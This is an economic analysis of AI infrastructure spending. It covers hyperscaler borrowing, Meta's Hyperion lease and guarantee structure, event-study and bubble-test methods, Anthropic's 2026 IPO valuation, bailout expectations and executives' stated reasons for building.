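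Brill, who manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold this debt, thinks the borrowing is less alarming than it looks. Hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. But that measure of earnings excludes the cost of replacing equipment, which matters for companies whose servers last six years or less. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. That forecast depends on earnings growing 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double them.

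Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to the economy moderate, partly because AI investment was only about 1% of American GDP, half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Their figures were for mid-2025, but the four hyperscalers' quarterly capex has since risen by more than 80%. According to Yicai, the Fed now thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

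### One campus in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can obtain a data centre without putting most of the debt in its own accounts. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, which own 80% to Meta's 20%. The venture pays for the buildings, power and cooling, mostly with money borrowed from bond investors. At the time, Meta expected these to cost about $27 billion, excluding servers.

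Fitzgerald reports that Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, it must compensate the venture up to a fixed limit. Suppose the venture still owes $25 billion when Meta leaves and can sell the campus for $15 billion. If Meta pays $8 billion under this guarantee, the lenders lose the remaining $2 billion and the venture's owners lose everything they invested.

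Until the lease begins, Meta's balance sheet includes its stake in the venture but not the venture's debt or the future rent. Meta discloses the rent in the notes to its accounts. It has a similar arrangement in Texas, and Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20%.

The lease terms are also some evidence about motive. A company unsure of future demand might pay for the right to leave after four years, but one building to deter rivals, as in the Spence–Dixit model, probably would not. The evidence is weak, because the guarantee makes leaving expensive and Meta may have wanted a short first lease for accounting reasons.

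Many other companies use leases and guarantees in this way. The Fed counts over $1 trillion of leases that have not begun at seven large technology companies, plus over $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The European Central Bank (ECB) puts the figure at more than $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. These figures are the most the companies could have to pay over many years, so they are not comparable with debt. Data-centre developers use the leases to borrow, and high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders end up holding the riskiest slices of their debt. Lichtenberg also reports a BIS warning that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

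### What debt changes

Borrowing makes a wrong forecast more dangerous. Suppose a site costs $100 million and the owner borrows $80 million of it at 6%, repayable over ten years. The loan payments come to $10.9 million a year. The owner expected the site to bring in $16 million a year, but it brings in only $9 million. The owner now has to find another $1.9 million every year or default, whereas an owner who had paid cash would still collect the $9 million.

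Total borrowing is weak evidence of why companies are investing in AI, because companies may borrow for different reasons. A company with firm orders may borrow because a building earns money for decades. A company seeking a dominant position may borrow to build before its rivals do, and an overconfident company may borrow because it expects to repay easily.

Brill reports that lenders to AI projects increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger leases. If easy credit were driving the boom, they would be asking for little protection. But Yicai reports that the gap between the interest on corporate bonds and on government bonds is still below its long-run median. Lenders are more careful about the terms of AI deals than about the price of corporate risk in general.

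A bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues describes a contradiction between how lenders and shareholders assess AI companies. Private lenders charged AI-related companies a spread of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged others, while shareholders valued AI companies as if they would earn exceptional profits. The bulletin concludes that lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders may be overestimating the profits.

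Lenders and shareholders could both be right, though. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of failing, but if they survive, one will be worth $150 million and the other $1 billion. A lender gets the same interest from either and has no reason to treat them differently, but the second company's shares should cost several times as much. Also, most of the private borrowers are not the listed giants whose share prices look high, so the comparison is partly between different companies.

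### What moved share prices in October

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading, and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet and Amazon had left their capex guidance for 2026 unchanged, which is a reason to doubt that these moves reflected investors' views on AI spending.

Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value, two and a half times its capital budget for 2026. Even if investors had decided that everything it built that year was worthless, that would explain only two fifths of the loss. They must have changed their minds about something bigger, such as many later years of spending or the search business, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Amazon's advertising sales and its profit forecast for the holiday quarter also disappointed analysts. Chittum reports that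 Microsoft beat forecasts for sales and profit and spent less than analysts had predicted. Its shares could have risen for either reason.

An event study could separate these effects. The researcher first removes the part of each share's move that the whole market explains. If a company's shares normally move 1.1% for each 1% move in the market, and the market falls 2%, one would expect them to fall 2.2%. If they fall only 1%, the abnormal return is +1.2%. The next step is to collect many announcements and estimate

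abnormal return = a + b × capex surprise + c × sales surprise + d × profit surprise

The capex surprise is the new guidance minus what analysts expected, divided by the company's market value. If b is −1, investors regard an extra dollar of capex as wasted. If b is 0, they expect it to earn just the return they require, and if b is above 0, they expect it to earn more. Repeating the calculation with rivals' abnormal returns would show whether all rivals' shares fall, as the contest model predicts, or only those of newcomers, as entry deterrence predicts.

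Capex surprises are small relative to the companies' market value, so their effect on share prices is hard to detect. Suppose Alphabet adds $20 billion to its budget and investors think half of it is wasted. The $10 billion loss is about 0.3% of a company worth over $3 trillion, while its shares might easily move 1.5% in a day for unrelated reasons. Detecting the effect reliably would take about a hundred such announcements, and the four companies together give guidance only sixteen times a year. The effect on small rivals is easier to see. A neocloud worth $50 billion that lost $5 billion of expected profit would fall 10%, about as much as CoreWeave fell after the July report that Meta might sell compute.

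In a 1985 event study, John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that American industrial companies' shares usually rose when the companies announced larger capital budgets. Oil exploration was an exception, which the economist Michael Jensen took as evidence that oil companies were wasting their cash. If hyperscalers' shares clearly fell on capex news alone, their case would resemble that of the oil companies.

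Tests for explosive prices take another approach. They check whether a price grows faster the higher it already is:

change in price = a + δ × previous price + error

If δ is above zero, the price is explosive. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu applied such a test to the Nasdaq and dated the start of the explosive phase to mid-1995, when the index was near 1,000. It passed 5,000 in 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in 2002. The test found a real pattern but was a poor guide to what the shares were worth, since an investor who sold in mid-1995 would have received less than one who sold at the bottom of the crash.

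For AI companies, the test would have to use share prices relative to expected profits, because the profits of companies such as Nvidia have risen sharply too. The broader market shows little sign of recent acceleration on that measure. Yicai reports that the S&P 500's price relative to expected profits fell over the past year because profit forecasts rose. Shares are still expensive by historical standards, and the extra return investors demand for holding them instead of safe bonds is near the bottom of its historical range.

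### What fund managers think

Professional investors also have doubts. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, more respondents thought companies were investing too much than too little, by 20 percentage points. Those who thought companies were investing too much had not outnumbered the others for about twenty years. Many of the same managers held shares in the large technology companies. They may have doubted the returns but feared falling behind other funds. However, the survey's question was about companies in general, and the results are now a year old.

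In the Fed's more recent survey, conducted in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Some were worried about share prices and complicated financing, but others were worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't measure concern about overinvestment alone.

### What Anthropic's share price requires

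Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold the public 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. These suppliers therefore provided about a fifth of the money, so the sale was much less circular than some of the earlier deals.

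Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026). By the close of the next day, the price was $88.91 and the company was worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*), almost 24 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the end of October, Alphabet was worth about seven times its revenue on the same measure.

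How fast Anthropic must grow to justify such a price depends on how much of its revenue it eventually keeps as profit. If investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, and the company issues no more shares, it would have to be worth $2.58 trillion after five years and $4.15 trillion after ten. The table uses assumed valuations of 25 times yearly profit after five years and 20 times after ten.

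| Share of revenue kept as profit | Revenue needed after five years ($bn) | Yearly growth over five years | Revenue needed after ten years ($bn) | Yearly growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 515 | 50% | 1,040 | 31% |
| 30% | 344 | 38% | 692 | 26% |
| 40% | 258 | 31% | 519 | 23% |

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so growth of 38% a year would be a sharp slowdown. The profit margin would be harder to achieve. To keep 30% of its revenue after paying tax at 25%, the company needs a pre-tax profit of 40% of revenue. It now spends 58% of revenue on compute, which would leave 2% for staff and everything else. The trend is encouraging, since a year earlier Anthropic took in only 68 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

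At the opening price, the growth required in the middle row would have been 45% a year instead of 38%. Nobody can forecast a young company's growth that precisely, which may be why the price could fall by a fifth in two days. The price could also be reasonable for Anthropic alone while prices across the industry are too high, if OpenAI's investors are counting on the same customers.

The share sale also makes Anthropic a safer customer for the cloud companies. In the earlier example, where Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its cash would have lasted until about early 2029, and the new money would extend that to late 2030.

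That week the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since early 2020. Doctorow argues that managers build to please shareholders, and the new budgets that the hyperscalers will announce in January will be a first test of that argument. If the companies cut their plans even though no customers have cancelled, share prices probably drive more of the spending than executives admit. Budgets that rise as planned would count against his argument.

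### Whether anyone is counting on a rescue

Burry's charge that chief executives expect to be too big to fail implies that someone will pay if AI disappoints. Lenders who believed this would charge less interest. Roughly,

extra interest = chance of default × share of the loan lost × (1 − chance of rescue)

If a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting each year and lenders would lose half their money in a default, the lenders need about 2 percentage points of extra interest. If they think there is a 50% chance of a rescue, they need only 1 point.

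Amazon is unlikely to default, so its bonds would have low spreads even if investors expected no rescue. Changes in spreads and the spreads of weaker borrowers are more informative. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, told two members of the European Parliament that hyperscalers' large bond issues had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. Oracle's spreads have widened as investors questioned how much it needs to borrow. Private lenders charge AI-related companies about the same as other borrowers. This would all be hard to explain if lenders were sure of a special rescue for AI. They could still think a rescue is possible, since AI loans may be riskier than other loans with the same interest rate.

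Bond prices are also only indirect evidence of what executives believe. When the American government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, lenders got their money back while shareholders lost most of theirs. Chief executives hold shares, so they have little reason to want that sort of rescue.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that the US government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within a day, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

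A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres and servers. It also wanted grants and loan guarantees for the manufacturers that supply them. Companies receive a tax credit whether or not their investment makes a profit, so asking for one doesn't show that OpenAI expects to fail. But the government has shown that it will support a company it considers strategically important. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

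Sacks's argument holds if one developer fails, but not if the whole industry fails at once. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, according to the Fed. Much of that exposure is unrelated to AI, but if losses threatened the banks, officials might rescue them regardless of any promises made about AI companies. On present evidence, lenders are not relying on such a rescue, but it is unclear whether executives are.

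### Why executives say they are building

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" for Google than the risk of overinvesting. He added that Google could find other uses for any surplus. This reasoning can be sound even for a company with no rivals, though critics often quote it as proof that fear of rivals drives the spending.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 40 and brings in 100 if a customer needs it, but nothing otherwise. Building it pays if the chance of selling it is at least 40%, so a sensible company will build some capacity that will probably stand idle. If a customer it turns away would go to a rival and stay there, costing it another 100 in later profit, the company should build even when the chance is only 20%. Pichai's remark fits both calculations, but rivalry and lock-in explain only the capacity with a 20% to 40%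 chance of being sold. Google was short of compute in the autumn of 2026, so the decision he was defending looks good so far.

Mark Zuckerberg's reasons are more clearly about rivals. In a July 2024 interview, he said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but called their decisions rational because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of investing too little was higher. This is close to the contest model, in which each company acts sensibly but their combined spending is excessive.

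Zuckerberg has also said he wants to escape other companies' control. In a 2024 open letter, he complained about the limits Apple places on Meta's apps and argued that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed AI system. A company could spend heavily for this reason without planning to dominate others.

Andy Jassy talks mostly about demand. On Amazon's October call he described AI as "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the capital spending over 25 years would be more convenient but was not possible. He believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual sales from $184 billion to about $360 billion. If sales fall far short of that, he will have overestimated demand or Amazon's share of it.

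Jassy's hurry needs further explanation, because if customers could easily change provider later, Amazon could win them later too. He hinted at a reason when he told investors that customers who spend more on AI also spend more on AWS's ordinary storage, databases and networking. A new AI customer would then bring Amazon more revenue than the rent on the chips. This is consistent with Amazon investing to meet expected demand, but also with it trying to win customers before they settle on another provider.

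None of the three told investors that he wanted to keep rivals out of the market. This is weak evidence that they don't want to, because any competent lawyer would advise against saying so. Internal documents like du Pont's are more reliable evidence of intent.

### What Microsoft's managers wrote to each other

One such document became public in 2024 through the American government's case against Google's search business. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott had first dismissed the AI work of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as game-playing stunts. When he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's, he became "very, very worried" and concluded that Microsoft was years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood and told her it explained why he wanted to "do this". The following month Microsoft announced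 its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

The email is good evidence that Microsoft started spending on AI because it feared a rival's computing infrastructure. The readable parts don't mention keeping newcomers out or raising prices later, but the court released the email with large parts blacked out.

Executives sometimes put such aims in writing. In its case against Meta, the FTC produced a 2008 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". That case, which Meta won in November 2025, concerned the purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp, so the email is not direct evidence about data centres.

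Scott was writing about a $1 billion investment by a company that had fallen behind. Microsoft now expects to spend $170 billion in a year and has customers waiting, so its reasons may have changed. If the FTC's investigation of Microsoft goes to court, the files could show what managers expected to gain from the much larger budgets of 2025 and 2026.
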